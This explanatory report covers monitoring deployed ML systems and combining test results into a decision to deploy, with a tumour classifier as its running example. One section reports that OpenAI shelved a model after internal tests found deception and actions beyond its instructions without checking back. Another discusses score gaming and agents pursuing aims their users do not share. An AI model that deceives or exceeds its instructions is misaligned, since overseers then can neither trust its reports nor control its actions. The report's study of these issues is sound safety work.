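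A team can shorten the wait by paying experts to label a random sample of recent cases. For the tumour classifier, radiologists could read 100 randomly chosen images a week without seeing the classifier's answers. The sample has to include images the classifier labelled with high confidence, because checking only low-confidence cases would miss high-confidence mistakes. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe teams that send an agent's low-confidence answers to experts and also check a random share of the high-confidence ones.

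A random audit is a poor way to find rare errors. Out of 10,000 screening images, the classifier clears 9,410, and only five of those contain a tumour it missed. A radiologist who rereads 100 cleared images a week will find a missed tumour about once every 19 weeks. A random audit can therefore track overall accuracy, which depends mostly on false alarms, but not missed tumours. To track missed tumours, the hospital has to combine sources such as later diagnoses, cancer registries and the hidden test images.

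### An alarm rule for weekly audits

A weekly audit needs a rule for when to act. Suppose the hospital checks 100 cases a week and investigates if it finds nine or more errors. If accuracy is still 95%, it should find about five errors, but the number varies by chance. For n independent cases with an error rate of e, the chance of exactly k errors is:

(n choose k) × eᵏ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k cases out of n. The chance of nine or more errors is 6% when e is 5%, so the rule will raise a false alarm about three times a year. If accuracy falls to 90%, the rule fires in 68% of weeks and has a 90% chance of firing within two weeks. The table compares this rule with two alternatives.

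| Rule | Fires at 95% accuracy (falsely) | Fires at 92% | Fires at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 100, act on 9 or more errors | 6% of weeks | 41% | 68% |
| Check 100, act on 11 or more errors | 1% | 18% | 42% |
| Check 200, act on 16 or more errors | 4% | 54% | 86% |

Raising the limit to 11 reduces false alarms but delays detection of a real decline. Only more checking can reduce both the false alarms and the delay. The hospital should choose between the rules by comparing the burden of a needless investigation with the harm done in each extra week of poor performance.

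The rule also checks each week separately. Eight errors a week for four weeks would never trigger it, although 32 or more errors in 400 cases would occur less than 1% of the time if accuracy were still 95%. A second limit on the four-week total would catch such a slow decline. Breck and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring for both sudden and gradual declines.

False alarms become more frequent when a team monitors many things at once. If 40 alarms each go off falsely on 1% of days, independently of one another, there will be at least one false alarm on about a third of days. Shankar's interviewees complained about false alarms more than any other monitoring problem, and some had silenced alerts, which risks missing a real failure. None said their company had solved the problem. A sensible response is to let only a few alarms interrupt people, mainly those that measure harm directly,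 and to collect the rest in a weekly summary.

### Failures per mile

Failure rates per unit of exposure can also show whether a system is improving. Pan, Hong and Xie test this with the Californian self-driving data, which contain 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) reported by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company, they model the expected number of disengagements in month t as:

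miles driven × e^(α + βt)

Here α sets the starting rate and β is the monthly trend. A negative β means disengagements per mile are falling. The 95% intervals in the table come from the estimates of α and β.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
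| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's rate appears to fall by 2% a month, but this trend is not distinguishable from zero after correcting for the extra variation in its monthly counts. The usual model for counts, the Poisson distribution, assumes that the variance equals the average. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that the model assumes, perhaps because the routes or the fleet changed. Correcting for this multiplies the standard error by the square root of 2.03, from 0.011 to 0.016. The estimated trend is −0.021, which looked like weak evidence of improvement with the smaller standard error. Cruise and Pony AI still show clear improvement after the same correction.

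Fewer disengagements don't necessarily mean fewer crashes. The count rises when a cautious safety driver takes over early, but not when a driver fails to notice a danger. A company could improve its figures by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which might make crashes more likely. A company that moves its tests from city streets to quiet suburbs will also probably have fewer disengagements with the same software. Pan, Hong and Xie warn against adding crashes and disengagements together without a model of their severity, because crashes are much rarer and more serious.

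The hospital has the same problem if it counts failures by how often radiologists overrule the classifier. That number will fall if the classifier improves, but also if radiologists stop checking.

Exposure also matters when judging a repair. Suppose staff recorded ten failures in 50,000 images before a fix and four in 40,000 afterwards. The failure rate has halved, but even if the fix did nothing, four or fewer of the 14 failures would come after it about 18% of the time, so the team should keep recording failures before it declares the problem solved.

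### Gradual release and rollback

Several of Shankar's interviewees release a new model in stages. It first runs in shadow mode, processing live cases beside the old model, but nobody acts on its answers. The team then uses its answers for a small share of cases and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. Shadow mode suits the tumour classifier, because its answers don't change what is in the images. It works badly for a system that recommends products, since customers can't respond to recommendations they never see.

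If the new model fails, staff need to restore the old version quickly. Breck and colleagues advise practising this when there is no emergency. Restoring the old version helps only if the new model caused the failure. After the archive update, the old classifier would misread the dark images just as badly, so the hospital would have to restore the archive software or switch the classifier off.

Shankar's interviewees also keep a simpler model as a backup or add fixed rules. One team's customer-service chatbot kept suggesting opening hours without access to the real ones, so the team blocked any reply that mentioned a time, which was quicker than retraining the model.

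### Events that require retesting

A change to any part of the system can make earlier test results out of date. Retesting everything after each small change would be too expensive, so the hospital should decide in advance which events require which tests.

| Event | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates or retrains the model | Everything, including subgroups and calibration |
| The archive software changes | The same stored images before and after, which should give identical results |
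| A new scanner arrives | Accuracy and confidence on labelled images from that scanner |
| The clinic starts to accept children | Accuracy for children, before the classifier reads their images |
| Doctors change the definition of a tumour | Old test images with new labels |
| The hospital changes the alarm threshold | Missed tumours, false alarms and radiologists' workload |
| An audit alarm fires | The cases behind the alarm, then any group of patients or scanners they have in common |

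A calendar date belongs on the list as well, because gradual drift may never produce a single event that anyone notices.

### What practitioners do

Many of Shankar's interviewees handled gradual drift by retraining often, sometimes daily or even hourly. They worried more about missing or corrupted data than about slow changes in the world. None described a scientific way of choosing how often to retrain, and one company started a new round whenever the last one finished. A hospital can't easily retrain this often, because its labels arrive slowly and each new model needs testing, so slow drift is probably a bigger problem in medicine than these interviews suggest.

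Teams that run agents rely mostly on people to check the outputs. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed practitioners about 86 agent systems in use or in pilot trials, and studied 20 cases in depth. Of the 31 practitioners who answered the question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check outputs and 52% used a language model as a judge, often together with human review. Because so few answered, the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. In 15 of the 20 detailed cases, the team had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials that compared two versions on real users.

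The teams also limited how much an agent could do alone. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some could only read data or write reports for an engineer to act on. These restrictions probably prevent more harm than any alarm, because they apply before a failure happens. But because of them, the agents' records in use are weak evidence of how they would perform with more freedom.

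In Shome's interviews, too, automatic alerts had not replaced human judgement, and practitioners still compared current predictions with those of previous weeks by eye to spot a gradual decline. All three studies recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, and organisations that monitor their systems badly have little reason to volunteer. Ordinary practice may well be worse than the interviews suggest.

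## Combining the results into a decision to deploy

By the end of testing, the hospital has dozens of mixed results for the tumour classifier. The classifier does well at the three original hospitals, badly on an older scanner and worse still on a rare type of tumour. An assessor can combine such results in four main ways.

| Method | What the hospital gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | One number that ranks systems | A good result can hide a dangerous one |
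| Reliability profile | A separate score for each dimension | Two readers can draw opposite conclusions |
| Minimum thresholds | A pass or fail on each measure | Somebody has to justify every limit |
| Assurance case | A written argument that the system is fit for a stated use | The writers may look only for supporting evidence |

### The five score formulas

Corso and colleagues convert each of their five properties into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

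- Accuracy score = accuracy on familiar data
- Shift score = average of (accuracy on each changed dataset / accuracy on familiar data)
- Adversarial score = accuracy under attack / accuracy on familiar data
- Calibration score = 1 − (average expected calibration error / 0.5)
- Detection score = average AUC of several out-of-distribution detectors

The calibration average includes the familiar data as well as the changed datasets. The divisor of 0.5 is the error of a two-category classifier that is right half the time but always 100% confident.

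The tumour classifier's calibration errors are 0.03 on familiar images, 0.08 at the new hospital, 0.15 on the older scanner and 0.06 with added noise. Their average is 0.08, so the calibration score is 1 − 0.08/0.5, or 0.84. The table also lists the classifier's other scores and those of a rival product, system B.

| Score | Tumour classifier | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Shift | 0.88 | 0.95 |
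| Adversarial | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Calibration | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Detection | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Corso and colleagues combine the five scores into a weighted average, which they call the holistic reliability score. They used equal weights in their own analysis but say the application should determine the weights. They also warn that averaging loses detail, so the score is not comprehensive.

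They averaged the results across shifts, instead of taking the worst, because they wanted the top models to do well on every shift. Taking the worst result would serve that aim better, because an average can hide a large drop in performance on one scanner.

### Choosing the weights

The two products tie only because the weights are equal. A hospital group that plans to install a classifier at many new sites might care most about distribution shift and calibration. With weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.1, in the order of the table, system B scores 0.92 and the tumour classifier 0.87. A hospital that often receives scans of the wrong body part might choose 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.5, which gives the tumour classifier 0.90 and system B 0.86.

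Equal weights are not neutral either, because a gain of 0.01 means something different for each score. For accuracy, it means 100 fewer errors in 10,000 familiar images, while for calibration it means the average error is half a percentage point smaller. An equal-weight average counts these gains equally, but few hospitals would consider them equally valuable.

It's often better to compare systems by the number of errors each would make in use. Suppose some of the hospital's images come from the older scanner and the rest from its current ones, and system B keeps 95% of its accuracy on the older scanner. The tumour classifier's accuracy is 95% on current scanners and 76% on the older one, while system B's figures are 92% and 87.4%. If x is the older scanner's share of the images, the two are equally accurate when:

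95 − 19x = 92 − 4.6x

This gives an x of about 0.21, so the tumour classifier makes fewer errors unless the older scanner supplies more than about a fifth of the images. The hospital can check that share in its own records, which it can't do for a weight on "shift robustness". If missed tumours matter more than false alarms, the hospital can count the two separately and multiply each count by an agreed figure for how serious that error is.

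### A classifier that always gives the same answer

A simple way to test a scoring formula is to apply it to a useless system. Imagine a classifier that labels every image "no tumour" with 50% confidence, and test it on data in which half the images show a tumour. The published formulas give these scores:

- Accuracy is 0.5, because half the images are healthy.
- Shift is 1, because the classifier is right half the time on every changed dataset too, as long as each is also balanced.
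- Adversarial is 1, because no alteration to an image can change the answer.
- Calibration is 1, because the classifier is 50% confident and right 50% of the time.
- Detection is 0.5, because familiar and foreign images get identical scores, and each tie counts as half.

This classifier would never find a tumour, but its equal-weight average is 0.80, higher than that of either real product. With the weights for a hospital group opening new sites, it scores 0.90, which is higher than the tumour classifier's 0.87. Its score drops to 0.65 with the weights that emphasise detection.

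Corso and colleagues never proposed choosing a system by this score alone, and anyone who looked at the constant classifier's accuracy would reject it. But the same flaw is harder to notice in real systems. Suppose the developer raises the tumour classifier's accuracy on familiar images from 95% to 97% and nothing else changes. The accuracy score rises by 0.02, but the shift and adversarial scores both fall because their formulas divide by this accuracy. The overall score drops from 0.794 to 0.793, even though the classifier is better.

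Replacing the average with another formula doesn't solve this. A geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, penalises low scores more heavily, but it gives all three systems 0.76. Taking the lowest of the five scores is worse, because it ranks the constant classifier (0.50) above the two products (0.40 each).

Most of the problem comes from using ratios. If the assessor instead uses the actual accuracies on changed and attacked images, the constant classifier's average falls to 0.60, while the tumour classifier gets 0.78 and system B gets 0.77. The assessor can also set a minimum accuracy that a system must reach before it gets an overall score.

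The overall score for agents has a similar weakness. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness, using only the Brier score for predictability. An agent could complete one easy task out of 165 in the same way every time and give up on the rest, correctly reporting 100% confidence on the easy task and 0% on the others. If the easy task stays easy when conditions change, this agent gets a perfect reliability score of 1 with an accuracy of 0.6%.

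### Profiles, and why safety stays out of the average

A reliability profile keeps the scores separate, so no one has to choose weights. The hospital can see from a profile that system B is better on unfamiliar scanners and the tumour classifier is better at flagging foreign images, even though both average 0.79. A profile is also more useful to a developer, because poor calibration and poor robustness need different fixes.

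Each line of a profile should give the result in ordinary units, the number of cases, the margin of error and the worst-performing subgroup. The profile should also list any dimension that nobody tested, because readers can easily mistake a missing result for a good one.

Rabanser and colleagues publish a reliability profile as well as an average. Because the right profile depends on how an agent will be used, they let users exclude from the average the measures that compare the agent's steps between runs.

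Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average and treat it as a hard constraint, meaning a limit that good results elsewhere can't offset. Safety violations are rare and sometimes extremely harmful, so an average tends to hide them. Suppose an agent scores 0.7 for consistency, 0.8 for predictability and 0.9 for robustness, and causes a disaster in 1% of tasks, giving it a safety score of 0.99. Including safety would raise the agent's average from 0.80 to 0.85. Halving the number of disasters would then add only about 0.001, so a developer trying to raise the average would have almost no reason to prevent them.

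Their separate safety score still contains an average of its own:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An agent that causes a disaster of severity 1 in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that breaks a minor rule, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of tasks. An airline would much rather deploy the second agent, so it should set a limit on severe violations that is separate from any limit on the total.

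### Setting minimum thresholds

An organisation can decide whether to deploy a system by comparing its profile with set thresholds. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that it could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from an isolated trial into real use. For the tumour classifier, the hospital might write down the following requirements before testing.

| Requirement | Result | Verdict |
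|---|---|---|
| Misses at most 6% of tumours at the three hospitals | 5%, plus or minus 0.6 points | Pass |
| Misses at most 6% of any tumour type | 20% of one rare type | Fail |
| At least 90% accurate at every site and on every scanner | 85.5% at a new hospital, 76% on the older scanner | Fail |
| At most 5% wrong among answers with about 97% confidence | 10% wrong | Fail |

After a failure, the hospital can still deploy the classifier if it limits use to the three original hospitals and their current scanners, and has a radiologist read every image. Such restrictions help only if somebody can enforce them. Software can block images from the older scanner, but it can't exclude patients with the rare tumour, because nobody knows who they are until after the diagnosis. For those patients, the hospital has to rely on the radiologist or wait for a better classifier.

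Requiring a system to pass several thresholds increases the chance of rejecting a good one. If a hospital sets ten thresholds, and tests each so that a good system passes 95% of the time, a good system will fail at least one about 40% of the time if the results are independent. The hospital should keep the list short and test each item on more cases.

The deployment rule must also specify whether the measured figure or the whole confidence interval has to meet the limit. The choice can matter, as in the trial of IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported in 2018 that it found 87.2% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.8% to 91.2%. The measured figure met the target of 85% set in advance, but the program would have failed a rule that required the whole interval to lie above 85%. The US Food and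 Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it that year.

Where possible, a threshold should come from a requirement on the whole system. Suppose the hospital decides that the classifier and the radiologist together may miss at most 2% of tumours. If radiologists catch at least two-thirds of the tumours that the classifier misses, the classifier alone can miss up to 6%. That threshold becomes unsafe if radiologists catch a smaller share. If they start skimming and catch only a fifth, the combined miss rate could reach 4.8% even though the classifier still passes.

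### Who sets the thresholds

In aviation, regulators set limits on how often a failure may occur based on how much harm it would cause. A failure that could destroy an aircraft should occur less than once per billion flight hours, while US and European guidance allows hazardous failures up to once per 10 million hours and major ones up to once per 100,000. Corso and colleagues attribute the strictest figure to DO-178C, the aviation standard for software, but it comes from the guidance for whole aircraft systems. DO-178C requires more checks on how developers specify, write and test the code as the possible harm increases, but it doesn't require them to demonstrate a failure rate for software. This makes sense because no practical test could measure a rate as low as one failure per billion hours.

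Medical-device rules are less specific, and no American or European law sets one accuracy figure for every diagnostic program. In the United States, many manufacturers show that a new device is at least as safe and effective as one already on the market. In the European Union, the manufacturer must show that the benefits outweigh the risks, and an independent body checks the evidence for all but the lowest-risk devices. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical-device risks, requires the manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify them.

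Those rules assumed that a device would stay the same after approval, but a classifier may be retrained. The FDA can now approve a plan for future changes, which describes how the manufacturer will retrain the classifier and which tests each new version must pass. The manufacturer can then release updates that follow the plan without applying again. The thresholds in the plan are therefore at least as important as the original test results.

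Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. High-risk systems are a legal category that includes AI used in hiring and, under the Act as passed in 2024, AI in medical devices that need an independent check. The article sets no numerical threshold, but the provider has to state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. It also covers backup plans, attacks with altered inputs, and systems that learn from their own biased outputs.

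The Act's original dates for these duties were 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards, including a draft on accuracy and robustness numbered prEN 18229-2. A developer who follows a standard that the EU has formally adopted for this purpose is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, so the standards will largely determine what "appropriate" means in practice.

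In an article published before that standards work began, CSET argues that a single technical specification or test procedure for reliability would be a mistake. A system can cope well with new surroundings and still be easy to fool, so the requirements should depend on which kinds of reliability matter for each use. Article 15 allows for this, but its flexible wording could also let a provider choose an undemanding level and call it appropriate, unless the standards at least specify how to justify the choice.

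NIST's AI risk-management framework is voluntary. Pan and colleagues describe its four functions: govern (decide who is accountable), map (describe the context), measure, and manage (reduce the risks). Under the framework, someone should decide explicitly whether to go ahead with a system, and development or use should stop when the risks are unacceptable. The framework sets no thresholds, so a hospital that adopts it has to decide which risks are unacceptable.

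### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

The developers of the most capable AI models set many of their own thresholds. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

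According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and its own researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at handling tasks without human help, so weak capability was not the reason for shelving it.

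If OpenAI had averaged capability with safety, the improvement in capability could have outweighed the deception, which a minimum standard for safety prevents. The model's ability to work alone for longer also made its faults more serious, because it had more chances to exceed its instructions before anyone noticed.

In early August 2026, a different kind of threshold slowed the release of an Astra model, out of concern that it might be too capable. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Under its own preparedness framework, the company then had to put suitable safeguards in place before continuing at full speed. Sensibly, it had to act because its tests could not exclude the danger, without waiting for proof that the danger existed.

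OpenAI also tests models before its own staff use them. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend and can block internal use. This matters for agents because they can do damage inside the company long before public release.

The decision on GPT-6.1 is good evidence that OpenAI's threshold affects what it releases, since cancelling a planned launch is expensive. It is much weaker evidence that the threshold is set at the right level. OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator. Outsiders can also infer little from "didn't quite" about how far the model fell short.

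### Building an assurance case

A system can pass every threshold and still be unsafe if the thresholds, test data or assumptions were wrong. An assurance case sets out the reasoning from the results to the decision so that other people can check it. It starts with a claim about a stated use of the system and breaks that claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each one.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building such a case. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of the argument. The table applies the stages to the tumour classifier.

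| Stage | What the team has to justify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the model does within the larger system, and where | A second reader for adults on current scanners at three hospitals |
| Safety requirements | Why the model's limits are enough to keep the system safe | A 6% miss rate is acceptable if radiologists catch two-thirds of the misses |
| Data | Why the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Enough images of every tumour type, with labels from several radiologists |
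| Model learning | Why the developers chose this model and training method | Records of the versions they tried and their results on internal tests |
| Verification | Whether the model meets the requirements on data its developers haven't used | Miss rates by tumour type, age and scanner |
| Deployment | Whether it stays safe once connected to other software and people | Trials in the archive, hidden test images and a way to switch it off |

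The scope comes from a safety analysis of the whole system, such as the failure table that the hospital made before testing. AMLAS can't supply this analysis, because a model's safety depends on how it is used. For example, the same classifier might be safe as a second reader but dangerous as the only one.

Verification has to be independent of development. The team that checks the model keeps its own data and doesn't share them with the developers, who might otherwise adjust the model to fit them. If the model fails, the developers go back to an earlier stage. They may need more images of the rare tumour, or they may find that the requirement was unrealistic.

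Part of the finished argument might read like this:

- **Claim:** the classifier and a radiologist together miss at most 2% of tumours in adults scanned on current scanners at the three hospitals.
- **The classifier misses at most 6%.** The evidence is a test on 5,000 images with tumours, in which it missed 5%.
- **Radiologists catch at least two-thirds of its misses.** The evidence is a trial in which they read old images that the classifier had got wrong.
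- **Staff will notice if either figure gets worse.** The evidence is the plan for hidden test images and weekly audits.
- **Only suitable images reach the classifier.** The evidence is a test of the software that checks the scanner and the patient's age.

The overall claim could be true even if patients with the rare tumour did much worse, because the classifier misses 20% of their tumours. If radiologists catch two-thirds of the tumours it misses, nearly 7% still go undetected. To be honest, the case for deployment has to include this exception, and the hospital then has to decide whether the system is acceptable with it. The exception would be easy to overlook in a weighted score, because it would barely change the second decimal place.

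Pan and colleagues propose a similar document, which they call a reliability case. It covers the intended function, the operating conditions, the definition of failure, the measures, the tests, the monitoring and the limits of the claim. It should also list the changes that would make the evidence out of date, such as a new model, a revised document collection or different tools. The hospital's list of events that require retesting would serve this purpose.

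Even a good case leaves more doubt about its conclusion than about each supporting claim. If the conclusion depends on five supporting claims all being true, and the hospital is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 77% sure of all five if they are independent, and no less than 75% sure if they are not. This is a reason to keep the argument short and put the most effort into its weakest part.

The greater danger is that the writers start from the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An assurance case for a classifier could fail in the same way if its authors treat it as paperwork for a decision already made. The hospital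 can reduce this risk by paying someone outside the project to look for errors, and by recording each objection with the evidence that answered it.

### Gaming and properties that nobody measured

Any of these methods can mislead when people try to raise the score itself. Suppose the tumour classifier's developer wants a higher overall score before selling the product. The developer can add five mild kinds of image noise to the shift tests, which raises the shift score from 0.88 to 0.925. If the calibration error on each is 0.06, the calibration score also rises, to 0.86. Replacing the unfamiliar medical scans in the detection test with random noise, which is easier to recognise, might raise that score from 0.90 to 0.98. The overall score would then rise from 0.79 to 0.82, ahead of system B, without any change to the classifier.

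Buyers can prevent this trick by choosing the test data themselves, but it's harder to stop a developer from improving a model only on the kinds of case a known test covers. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores without fixing the underlying causes of failure could create a false sense of security. They add that an organisation could use a good score to justify deploying a system too early, and that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing aims its user doesn't share. A high score may therefore be necessary for deployment, but it isn't sufficient.

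In experiments described in the Stanford team's article for CSET, most changes to training improved one measure and had little effect on the others. A developer can therefore often improve a property that an assessor measures without damaging the rest. But even when everybody is honest, better scores may bring no improvement in a property that nobody measures, and that property could be the one that matters most, such as performance in real use.

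The team found exceptions, notably pretraining on large general datasets, which improved several measures at once. A developer who raises a score this way has somewhat more reason to expect gains on untested properties than one who makes a narrow adjustment. But the team saw these gains only on the measures it tested, and others may not have improved. A hospital can partly protect itself by keeping a few tests secret from the developer. If scores on the known tests rise between versions and scores on the secret ones don't, the developer has probably improved the model for the tests more than for patients.

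### The case for a single score

Despite these problems, a single score has uses. A developer who trains hundreds of versions of a model needs an automatic way to choose a few for closer study. Researchers need a summary to follow progress over several years, and Rabanser and colleagues calculate one to compare agents. Many people will also look for a single number whatever an assessor recommends, and without a broader one they will probably use accuracy.

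A published formula also makes disagreements easier to settle. A committee comparing two long profiles still has to decide whether better detection matters more than better calibration, and it may leave that judgement unstated or change it to suit a favourite supplier. When the weights are written down, anyone can see the judgement and recalculate the result. A 14-line profile also gives every vendor a good chance of finding a line on which its product ranks first.

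These arguments support using a score to rank systems, but not to approve them. The hospital should first reject any product that fails a threshold that matters for its patients. It can then score the rest with weights chosen before the tests, using actual accuracies instead of ratios, and try other reasonable weights. If the same product wins each time, the choice of weights hardly matters. If the winner changes, as it does between the tumour classifier and system B, the hospital can't choose by score alone. It has to decide which failures it most wants to avoid, and should record its reasons in the assurance case.
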